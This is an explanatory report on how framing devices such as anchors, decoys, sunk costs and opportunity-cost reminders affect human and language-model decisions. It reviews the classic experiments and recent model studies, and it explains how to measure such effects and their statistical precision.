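# How persuasion techniques such as anchoring and sunk-cost framing affect language model decisions

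## What are these persuasion techniques, and why should they not change a decision?

Anchors, decoys, appeals to sunk costs and opportunity-cost reminders are referred to here as framing devices. They change how a decision is presented without changing the options, and they can shift what people choose even though the right answer should stay the same. Salespeople, negotiators and project managers use them, sometimes without meaning to, and psychologists and marketing researchers have studied them since the 1970s. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now advise people on what to buy, what to pay and whether to continue a project, so the same devices appear in their prompts.

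Saying that these techniques should not change a decision assumes some standard of sound choice. Anchors, decoys and sunk costs each test whether a decision follows a fairly simple rule, though all three rules have exceptions. The opportunity-cost reminder differs because it can improve a decision.

### Anchors and reference prices

An anchor is a number that is shown before a judgment and may pull the judgment towards it. For example, a car seller might open at $12,000 before the buyer has worked out what the car is worth. In commerce, anchors are usually reference prices, which are prices shown for comparison, such as a crossed-out "was $80" beside "now $50", a manufacturer's list price, or a figure someone suggests.

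The classic demonstration of anchoring appears in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain it.

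Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring occurs because people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. That value can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. When they gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product, the median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

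The rule at stake is to ignore uninformative numbers. A number *n* is uninformative about a quantity *q* if learning *n* leaves the probabilities of the possible values of *q* unchanged, or P(*q* | *n*) = P(*q*). A wheel of fortune meets that condition and everyone in the room could see that it did. (The instructions did tell participants to reach their estimate by moving up or down from the number, so the experiment is better evidence of what an arbitrary starting point does than of how often people would adopt one unprompted.)

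An asking price usually carries some information about what a car is worth. The seller knows the car's history, and a list price reflects production costs and what other buyers have paid. Someone who knows little about cars should therefore move their estimate towards the asking price, though by less if the seller opens high with everybody. In an experiment, any shift towards a number chosen by spinning a wheel is a mistake. A shift towards a suggested price is a mistake only if it is larger than the price justifies, and experimenters rarely know how large a shift that is.

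### Decoys

A decoy is an added option that is clearly worse than one existing option, the target, but not clearly worse than the other, the competitor. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) illustrates this with six-packs of beer. One costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Which is better depends on how much the buyer cares about quality. If the shop adds a third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40, it is clearly worse than the first, which has a higher rating at the same price, but it is still cheaper than the second, so the first beer is the target. If the shop instead adds a beer at $3.00 with a rating of 70, the $2.60 beer is the target.

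The rule is that an inferior extra option should not reorder the others. Choice theorists call one version of it regularity. If *x* belongs to a set of options *A*, and *B* contains everything in *A* plus something more, then

Pr(*x* chosen from *A*) ≥ Pr(*x* chosen from *B*).

A new option can take customers away from *x*, but it cannot send *x* any new ones.

Huber and colleagues tested this by giving 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average across the six categories, and the target gained in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Hardly anyone picked the decoys. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect was much smaller, 53% to 56%, which Huber and colleagues attributed to students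 repeating their earlier answers. Decoys that were especially poor on the target's weak attribute, like the $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, raised its share by 13 points on average, while those that only added another level on its strong attribute raised it by 4, a gain too small to rule out chance.

Regularity has legitimate exceptions. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu can order that dish once a more expensive one is added. The diner's rule is about the whole menu, so it is reasonable for the choice to change with the menu. Someone choosing a beer might also take the presence of a second cheap beer as a sign that cheap beer is popular, since shops stock what sells. That inference has some force in a real shop, but much less when the person knows that the options are rows in a made-up table.

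### Sunk costs and responsibility for them

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Arkes and Blumer borrowed an example from the economist Richard Thaler in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). Two friends have tickets to a football game, one free and one bought for $12, and a blizzard begins. The friend with the free ticket wants to stay at home, but the other insists on going so as not to waste the $12.

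A decision should depend only on future costs and benefits. Suppose someone has spent *S* on a project, and continuing would bring benefits *B* at a further cost *C*. Continuing yields *B* − *C* − *S* and stopping yields −*S*. *S* appears in both, so it cancels, and continuing is worthwhile only if *B* exceeds *C*.

Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students about an aircraft company that had spent 90% of its $10 million research budget on a plane that radar cannot detect. The project was 90% complete, but a competitor had just launched a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Forty-one of the students said they would spend the remaining $1 million. In a different group, who were told that nothing had been invested yet, only 10 of 60 said they would spend $1 million on the same idea.

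The two versions differ in more than the money already spent. In the first, the remaining money buys a finished $10 million plane, while in the second it may buy only a $1 million one. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the second version with a $10 million budget, getting the same 10 out of 60. But that also multiplied the future cost by ten, so a student who ignored sunk costs entirely could still answer the two versions differently.

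Their ski-trip question has a similar weakness. Students imagined holding non-refundable tickets for two trips on the same weekend, a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Just over half, 33 of 61, chose Michigan. But when another group imagined winning a free choice between the two trips, with the same values attached, 44 of 86 also chose Michigan. That group had no sunk cost, so the $100 seems to have worked more like a reference price.

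Better evidence comes from a field experiment in which Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, buyers who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) also used real rewards. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a strictly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. Roughly a third of that effect reflected people's general attachment to things they own.

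Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or is responsible for it. Responsibility for the first decision may make the problem worse. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 study, business students played a financial executive. Some gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, saw five years of results, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Others inherited a predecessor's first decision. Staw reported that people put the most into the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

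This finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's scenario with 365 people. Participants gave more to whichever division was performing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, the study left out a step in which Staw's participants justified that choice, which may have weakened the sense of responsibility. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered (the researchers fixed their plan in advance), found partial support for Staw. So a language model that declines to escalate on Staw's task is not obviously doing better than people would.

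Past spending should affect a decision only through what it bought and what it implies about the future. A project that is 90% complete needs only the last 10%, which lowers *C*. Past spending can also be evidence about *B*. If a well-informed firm kept funding a project through several reviews, an outsider who knows little else has some reason to think the project is good. Arkes and Blumer discuss the related case of waiting for a bus, where the time already spent makes it more likely that waiting longer will be worthwhile.

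### Opportunity-cost reframing

Opportunity-cost reframing restates a choice to mention what else the same money or time could be used for. For example, when a shopper is about to buy a $1,000 phone, a friend might point out that the $700 model would leave $300 for a weekend away.

The friend has told the shopper nothing new, since anyone can subtract 700 from 1,000. But the weekend away is a real future cost of buying the more expensive phone, so the rule for sunk costs already requires her to count it. The reminder should change nothing if she had counted it, but if she had overlooked it, the reminder may bring her closer to the choice she would have made on full reflection. A changed answer after the reminder therefore can't be counted as an error in the way that a changed answer after a spin of the wheel can.

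Mentioning other uses for a buyer's money can still be a sales technique. A seller might do it beside a competitor's product but never beside their own, or name a use so attractive that the buyer forgets they would never pursue it. The test is whether the reminder moves the answer towards the buyer's own goals and budget.

### Why a machine might respond at all

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. A model fresh from its initial training on large amounts of text only continues what it receives, and may follow a question with more questions, so *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared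 the probabilities that such models gave to a fixed list of possible answers. Instruction tuning trains a model further to follow requests, and developers often combine it with training on human ratings of its answers. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps become part of the text that determines the answer. They can include a reason to ignore sunk costs, such as "the money is gone either way", or an elaborate justification for staying near the anchor.

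None of this involves tiredness or wounded pride, but some explanations of the human effects don't either. Huber and colleagues considered one in which the chooser compares every pair of options, as in a round-robin tournament, and picks the one with the most wins. The target beats the decoy and the competitor may not, so adding the decoy can give the target an extra win. Any system that compared options this way would show the effect. Anchoring could arise just as mechanically. The crossed-out price enters the model's calculation along with everything else in the prompt, and only training can teach the model to give it little weight. But in most human writing, a number appears in a question because it matters.

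The sunk-cost effect is harder to explain in models, since Arkes and Blumer traced it in people to a wish not to appear wasteful. Models most likely acquire it by imitation. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, argue that models trained on human text may inherit human tendencies, including escalation of commitment. Instruction tuning may not correct this, since Itzhak and colleagues generally found stronger biases in tuned models than in untuned ones.

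The same training text also contains many textbook explanations of why sunk costs do not matter, which should make a model less prone to the error, though how much is uncertain. When Arkes and Blumer asked students the ski-trip question, 20 of 61 economics students who had studied the concept in lectures and in their textbook that semester chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

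## How is a framing effect in a model measured?

The basic method is to give a model the same decision in two prompts that differ only in the framing device, collect many answers to each, and compare them. Any difference in the answers must then come from the device or from chance. The main difficulties are making sure that nothing else differs between the prompts and working out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

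### From paired prompts to a set of answers

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested for anchoring with a pair of prompts. In both, the model plays a marketing manager who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service package, and it picks a level from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The second prompt adds a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. They filled templates like this one with 200 different management scenarios so that no result would depend on a single scenario.

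Adding even one sentence to a prompt can change more than the experimenter intends. In a real office, someone who asks about 87% probably has a reason, so the number may work as a hint. Prices are even harder to vary in isolation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which raising a product's price from $5 to $8 led the model to assume that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. Simulated demand at first rose with the price. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt removes the ambiguity but makes those prices unusually prominent, so neither version fully isolates the effect of the product's price. Sunk-cost tests can have the same problem. In Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question, removing the past spending also changed what the remaining money would buy. A better pair of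 prompts keeps the future cost and benefit fixed and differs only in whether it includes the sentence about what the firm has already spent.

The next step is to vary the order of the options, because models often favour an option for its place in the list or the letter beside it. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) reports both tendencies across GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and telling the models that the order and labels were random did not help. Suppose a model leans towards the middle of any list of three, and the prompt always lists the competitor, then the target, then the decoy. Adding the decoy moves the target from the end of the list to the middle, and the target's share rises because of its new position, whatever the decoy's quality.

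Experimenters can correct for position bias by using every order equally often, which means two orders for a pair of options and six when a decoy adds a third. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in a random half of their tests. But with balanced orders, a model that always picks the first option will choose each of two options exactly half the time in both versions and will appear immune to framing. Experimenters should therefore also report how often the model chose the same position regardless of which option was there.

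The next step is to run each prompt repeatedly. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters when a model selects each token, and at temperature 0 it takes the most probable one. Measuring only at temperature 0 can badly misrepresent a model that is nearly split. If mentioning past spending raises the probability of answering "continue" from 45% to 55%, a one-word answer at temperature 0 switches from "stop" to "continue", and a 10-point shift looks like a 100-point one. A shift from 5% to 45% would not show up at all. Lin (2025) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers, because of rounding in the computation and because providers update models without announcing it. Lin therefore recommends repeated runs at any temperature and recording the model version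 and date.

Each answer should come from a fresh conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers may keep new ones consistent with them. Instead of asking one question many times, researchers can ask many questions of the same form. For example, *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) averages over about 150 scenarios for each combination of conditions.

### Three formulas

The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far the anchors did:

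Anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a model estimates the value of a used bicycle after a prompt that mentions either $200 or $600, and the median estimates are $340 and $440. The index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, or 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, the median estimates were 25 after the wheel landed on 10 and 45 after it landed on 65, so the index is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

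Medians matter here because models occasionally produce extreme numbers. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that 3% to 4% of a model's estimates of invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor, enough to make a mean useless. The index also doesn't separate the effects of the two anchors, so it is worth adding a third version of the prompt with no anchor. If the median for that version is $430, the $200 anchor caused nearly all of the difference.

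Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, includes that third version and uses logarithms, so that proportional changes count equally in both directions:

Log anchoring index = ln(estimate after high ÷ estimate after low) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

Jhang sets the anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5. For a true value of 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. Estimates of 330 and 270 would then give 0.20 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.25 again.

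The decoy effect is a difference between two shares:

Decoy effect = target's share with the decoy − target's share without it

Suppose a model picks the target in 100 of 200 answers without the decoy. With the decoy, it picks the target 96 times, the competitor 64 times and the decoy 40 times. The target's share of all answers falls from 50% to 48%, an effect of −2 percentage points. If the experimenter leaves out the 40 decoy answers, the target's share is 96 of 160, or 60%, an effect of +10 points.

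Both numbers are correct, but only the first bears on regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise an existing option's share. Standard choice models imply this rule even when they allow for considerable randomness. In these models, each choice comes from a ranking of the options, and the ranking may vary from one choice to the next. Any ranking that puts the target first among three options still puts it first when the decoy is removed, so adding the decoy can only lower the target's share or leave it unchanged. If the target's share of all answers rises by more than chance allows, no fixed mixture of rankings can account for the language model's answers, and the decoy must have changed how the target and the competitor compare.

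In the invented example the target's share fell, so regularity holds. The +10 points show a weaker effect, in which the decoy took 36 answers from the competitor and only 4 from the target. This breaks a stricter rule, found in some choice models, that a new option takes from the existing ones in proportion to their shares. It is also surprising, because a decoy resembles the target and should compete mainly with it. An experimenter who reports only the second figure can claim a decoy effect even though the target's share fell, which can happen with models that sometimes choose the decoy.

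For sunk costs the usual measure is a difference in continuation rates:

Sunk-cost effect = share who continue when the prompt mentions past spending − share who continue when it does not

If a model chooses to continue in 68 of 160 answers when the prompt mentions past spending and in 48 of 160 when it doesn't, the framing effect is 42.5% − 30%, or 12.5 percentage points.

These measures suit a choice or an estimate on a fixed scale. For shopping tasks, some researchers instead express a cue's effect as the price difference that would offset it.

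### How precise is the result?

If 80 of 160 answers choose the target, the share is 50%, but another 160 answers would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 160), or about 0.040. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.7 points, either way, so it runs from about 42% to 58%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many answers. A rate of zero is also uncertain. By Bose's calculation, 0 out of 160 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

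A difference between two shares is less certain than either share, because both contribute error. For the sunk-cost example:

√(0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 160 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 160) ≈ 0.053

The effect is therefore 12.5 points, plus or minus 10.4, which gives a range of about 2 to 23. In the decoy example, the change of −2 points has a margin of almost 10 points either way, so we can't tell from it whether the target gained or lost.

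Detecting a small framing effect takes many answers. *CogBias* (2026) uses 100 per condition, which by its own calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. When answers split evenly between two options, that difference is 25 percentage points. A study would need about 480 answers per condition to have the same chance of detecting the 9-point effect that Huber and colleagues found on average in their students.

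All of this treats the answers as separate draws, which is reasonable for estimating how often this version of this model chooses the target when it receives exactly this prompt. Experimenters usually want to draw a broader conclusion, and for that purpose 160 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 160 people. The people differ in income, taste and experience with the product, while the model's answers all come from the same trained network reading the same words. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a researcher who generates 1,000 completions and analyses them as 1,000 participants, which produces a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

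A standard correction shows how much this can matter. If answers come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the answers within a group are (from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical), then

effective sample size = total answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose the 160 answers are 20 answers to each of 8 wordings, and *ρ* is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 160 ÷ 10.5, or about 15, and the margin of error on a 50% share grows from 7.7 to about 25 percentage points. For this reason, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies a different kind of model behaviour, treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. Counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

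Paired prompts somewhat reduce the influence of wording on the result. If a wording raises the share of target choices by the same amount in both versions, subtracting one share from the other cancels the increase. The subtraction doesn't cancel the effect of a wording that makes the framing device itself stronger or weaker.

### Repeating the test in other words

*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), Pagliaro's Bias Strength Index study, examines how much the effect varies between wordings. According to Bose, Pagliaro tested eleven biases in eight models with paired prompts and split the uncertainty in each result into sampling error and error from the phrasing of the prompt. The phrasing error was larger for most biases. Many effects of some size were statistically significant in an analysis of the individual answers but not in a conservative test that treated each wording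 as one observation.

Invented numbers show how the same data can give both results. Suppose an experimenter writes five versions of a sunk-cost pair and collects 200 answers to each prompt, and the five effects are 20, 12, 9, 3 and −4 points. The average is 8. Pooling all 2,000 answers gives a margin of about 4.4 points, so the effect looks secure. Treating the five wordings as five observations gives a margin of about 11, and the interval runs from −3 to 19. The uncertainty in the average has two parts:

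variance of the average effect = *τ*² ÷ *W* + *σ*² ÷ (*W* × *n*)

Here *W* is the number of wordings, *n* the number of answers to each prompt, *τ*² the variance of the true effect across wordings, and *σ*² the sampling variance for one pair of answers. Collecting more answers to each prompt shrinks only the *σ*² term, so shrinking the *τ*² term requires more wordings.

An experimenter who uses a single wording cannot estimate *τ*². One who wrote only the first of the five prompts would report a 20-point effect with a margin of about 10, and one who wrote only the fifth would report no effect, though both results would be correct for the prompt used. A finding from one prompt can show that a framing device is able to influence a model, but it does not reliably measure the typical size of the effect. A null result from one prompt is no more reliable than a positive one. Bose's own experiments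 have this limitation, as Bose acknowledges, because they generally use one fixed textbook scenario and one invented scenario for each effect.

A change in wording can also reduce one bias and increase another. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that more detailed prompts improved models' resistance to one bias by up to 14.9% and reduced their resistance to another by up to 8.8%, so no single level of detail would have been neutral for both.

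To separate the effect of wording from random variation, *BiAxisBias* (2026) gave eight models statements in five equivalent wordings each. For 40 of the statements per model, it also repeated a single prompt. It then compared sets of three wordings with three runs of the same prompt, so that both had the same number of chances to produce a changed answer. If the answer changes more often across wordings than across repeated runs, the excess is due to the wording.

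Rewording also gives researchers more chances to find an effect by chance. Model answers are inexpensive, so a researcher can try thirty phrasings and report only the one that worked. Jhang guarded against this by publishing the hypotheses, and the smallest effect that would matter for each, before collecting the main data. In the first stage of the experiments, Jhang tested whether requesting several estimates instead of one changes various biases. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one of those effects exceeded Jhang's minimum.

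### Memorised items, missing answers and human benchmarks

Because the classic experiments are in the training data, a model given the ski-trip question may reproduce the textbook's advice or the behaviour that the textbook attributes to people. Neither response is much evidence of how the model would handle a real refund decision. Lin advises against reusing classic items word for word and suggests comparing them with new items that have the same structure.

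Bose did this for several effects, with a striking result for conformity, the tendency to go along with a group that is plainly wrong. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B gave the group's wrong answer in 46% of trials on the textbook task, which asks about the lengths of lines. On an invented version with strings of symbols the figure was 4%. Recall of the famous experiment is the obvious explanation, though the Llama models also found the symbols harder, with up to 10% errors when there was no group to follow. (Bose also ran versions that did not name the experiment, which separates memory of the items from a response to the label.)

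Good test items for anchoring would have unfamiliar wording but concern quantities the model has some information about. A new item about an invented quantity is not necessarily better than a familiar item, because the model has no information about that quantity, and moving towards the only number in the prompt may be sensible.

Some answers contain no choice. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested, with one billion parameters, failed to choose an option in 33% of tests, and it also had one of the lower bias scores. Random answers average out to no bias on their measure, so a low score can reflect confusion as easily as good judgment. Refusals are a bigger problem when they are more common in one version than in the other. Suppose a model continues in 72 of 160 answers when the prompt leaves out the past spending. When the prompt includes it, the model refuses 40 times and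 continues in 60 of the other 120 answers. Dropping the refusals gives an effect of 5 percentage points. Counting them all as "stop" gives −7.5, and counting them all as "continue" gives 17.5, so reporting that range is more honest than reporting only the 5.

Experimenters can also miss refusals. Bose's software at first recorded them as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the refusals contained curly ones. In one task about dividing points between groups, the model had refused up to 24% of the time.

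If the answers are free text, researchers have to sort them into categories, often using a second model. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found that two sorting models, Olmo and Qwen, led to opposite and statistically significant conclusions about the same set of answers. A forced choice between labelled options avoids this problem but is less like ordinary advice.

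Comparing models with people is also difficult because the human figure often comes from one old experiment. Bose's human benchmark for the sunk-cost effect is about 35 points, based on Arkes and Blumer's 1985 article and a later meta-analysis. But in that article, the effect was 69 points for the question about an aircraft project and about 3 for the one about ski trips. A model with a 20-point effect would look much more rational than people by the first figure and much less rational by the second. It is fairer to give people the same prompts as the model. Even then, Lin argues, a difference in average scores means little without evidence that the questions measure the same thing in people and models.

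## Do irrelevant numbers shift a model's estimates and judgments?

Irrelevant numbers often shift a model's answers, but the size of the shift varies widely. Several recent models barely change their answers when a random number precedes a factual question. Others, when asked to find the errors in a text, report almost exactly the number stated in the prompt. The effect depends heavily on what the model already knows and on what the prompt implies about where the number came from.

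### Estimates of facts and forecasts

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) reports one of the first systematic tests. Lou and Sun gave 62 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and added a high or low figure to the prompt, presented as an expert's view. GPT-4's anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with about 0.61 for people.

The stronger GPT models of the time were still susceptible to anchoring. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor telling the model to ignore the hint removed the effect. Showing the high and low hints together helped, but this requires someone to supply the opposite hint. It also doesn't show that the model got better at judging how much weight a number deserves, because a model that averaged every number in the prompt would also look balanced after two opposite hints.

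According to Jhang's review, a later study by Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models and found less anchoring in the larger ones and in reasoning models. AnchorBench, a set of tests that Borjigin and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on language models, compares plausible anchors with irrelevant ones, which Lou and Sun could not do with their expert hints. It also varies how the anchor enters the prompt.

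How the anchor is presented could matter a good deal. A question such as "is it more or less than 450?" forces the model to use the number, whereas it can ignore one mentioned in passing. To show how many choices an experimenter has to make, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combines both kinds of presentation with different models, questions, anchor distances, system prompts and rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 ways to run one simple anchoring test.

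Jhang's own experiment separates the number from its source most cleanly. It uses 50 factual questions, and the same anchor comes from either an unrelated random-number generator or a "reliable reference source", depending on the version of the prompt.

The random numbers had little average effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the index for gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, was only 0.04. But Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95, meaning its answers followed the number almost completely even though the prompt had just described the number as random. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen's index fell to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20, so the answer format can change how susceptible a model looks.

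These results are encouraging for the recent models, but the test was easy for them. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the formal tests. The formal tests of random anchors on Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b found no significant effect, which does not show that there is none. A model that has memorized the height of a mountain can state it, whatever number comes first. Bose found an extreme difference between recall and estimation in one open model, which had an index of zero on familiar facts and of 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities.

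Quantities that a model can estimate but not recall, such as a house price or a project's cost, fall between those extremes. Jhang's questions provide little evidence of how the most recent models behave when estimating them.

### Judgments about a case or a piece of work

A prison sentence or a grade has no correct value for the model to remember, so factual knowledge offers less protection against irrelevant numbers. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested a sentencing judgment on Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, for other software to use. Each prompt gave the sum of two dice, then described the same shoplifting case. Jev divided its probability among prison sentences from three to nine months, and the researchers calculated the average. They collected 500 responses for each dice total from 2 to 12.

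When the dice total went from 3 to 9, Jev's average sentence rose by about nine days, from 6.25 to 6.55 months. In a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues, the same change in the dice total raised people's average sentence from 5.28 to 7.81 months, a shift about eight times as large.

That comparison probably overstates Jev's resistance to anchoring. In the human experiment, the dice determined the prosecutor's demand, so participants saw the number as a proposed sentence, whereas Jev was given it as a stray remark about dice. Jev also reported very low confidence in its answers, with an average score that never exceeded 17.6%, and the average sentences it gave stayed fairly close to six months, the middle of the scale.

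The sentence also did not rise steadily with the dice. It fell between totals of 2 and 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards, so the effect is hard to describe as a simple pull towards the number. The dice were clearly irrelevant, but Imperatrice and colleagues used only one case and one wording, so the narrow confidence interval around the nine-day shift, from 0.287 to 0.318 months, applies only to this prompt. They did write adapted versions of the scenarios for the other biases they studied.

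Numbers also appear in prompts during ordinary use. Developers often have one model grade another's work, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and then grade the revision. If the first score is still in the prompt, it may influence the second.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models, using the same 20 answers throughout. The basic prompt contained only the task, the answer and a guide to scoring from 0 to 5. A second version added that the answer was a revision. The full template also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers picked at random from scores below the acceptance threshold of 4.

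Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the full template than with the basic prompt. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable change. Because of the lower scores, Claude accepted answers 22 percentage points less often, and GPT-4.1 14 points less often. Scores for code reviews hardly changed, while those for summaries, creative writing and factual answers fell by about 0.3 points on average.

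It is less clear how much of this came from the earlier score itself. GPT-4.1's grades for one piece of creative writing averaged 5.00 with the basic prompt, 4.80 with the revision wording and 4.36 with the full template. Calling the answer a revision therefore accounted for about a third of the drop. Within the full template, it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the model had been moving its grade towards the earlier score, 1.0 should have lowered the grade more than 3.9 did.

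In a summarisation task, by contrast, GPT-4.1's grade rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score (an anchoring index of 0.27). A warning to disregard the earlier score and the other revision details removed that relationship, but the grade was still 0.46 points lower with the full template than without it. Something else in the template must also lower grades, perhaps the suggestion that the work had already failed once. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that separating these explanations would require a matching template with an irrelevant number.

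The researchers also tested the template on 441 real cases from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. In 222 of these, an older model had chosen the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them with the basic prompt and 23.0% with the revision wording, but only 11.3% when the full template included the old, wrong category. Since the revision wording alone didn't reduce corrections, the wrong category is the most likely cause of the drop. The researchers then attached a wrong category to 219 cases that the older model had classified correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. These anchors are labels, so the experiment is less direct evidence about numbers. However, people had already established the right answers, so the changes are demonstrably mistakes.

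The largest shifts come from prompts that state an answer. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each of which contained three to seven. Some prompts said that the passage had exactly two more errors than it did, and others said exactly two fewer. Raising the stated count by four in this way made GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors.

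For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the change was only 0.1 to 0.2. Both models reported two to three errors too few on average with every prompt, so the small change doesn't mean they are better proofreaders.

Models sometimes invented errors to reach the stated number. One passage had four errors, and without a hint GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When the prompt said there were six, it reported "theirselves" again and added five false errors, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. A low number could also make models report fewer errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from reporting 11 errors in one passage to two.

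Even the correct number did little to improve the models' corrections. Yang repeated part of the experiment with 83 passages and asked for corrected versions. Telling the models the true number of errors raised their score for reporting that number by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. An evaluation based on the reported counts would have shown a large improvement, mostly because the models repeated the number in the prompt.

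Numbers inside pictures can have a similar effect. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), six models that accept images scored 700 pictures with a number from 0 to 10 embedded in them. The number explained between 18% and 77% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model. The surrounding words mattered too: with one wording, Qwen3-VL-4B copied an embedded 8 completely, while an abstract number with no context had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. (Some researchers also use "anchoring" for the pull of whatever comes first, as in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which measures how the first search result influences an agent, but that effect does not depend on a number.)

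### When is it reasonable to move towards the number?

Many of these shifts could be defended as sensible. If a model is unsure of an answer, a figure in the prompt may well be the best evidence available. Bose makes this point about invented quantities.

A standard formula shows how far the defence goes. Suppose the model's own estimate and the number in the prompt are both unbiased, and their errors are independent. The most accurate way to combine them is

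combined estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × number in the prompt

*w* = *v*(own) ÷ (*v*(own) + *v*(number))

where *v* is the variance of each one's error. If the high and low anchors are equally reliable, the anchoring index of someone who follows this rule is exactly *w*. GPT-4's index of 0.45 in Lou and Sun's experiment is therefore what we would expect from a careful forecaster who thought that the expert's errors had about 20% more variance than its own. That seems a perfectly reasonable opinion of an expert. The index alone can't show that GPT-4 was biased, because nobody knows what the right value of *w* was.

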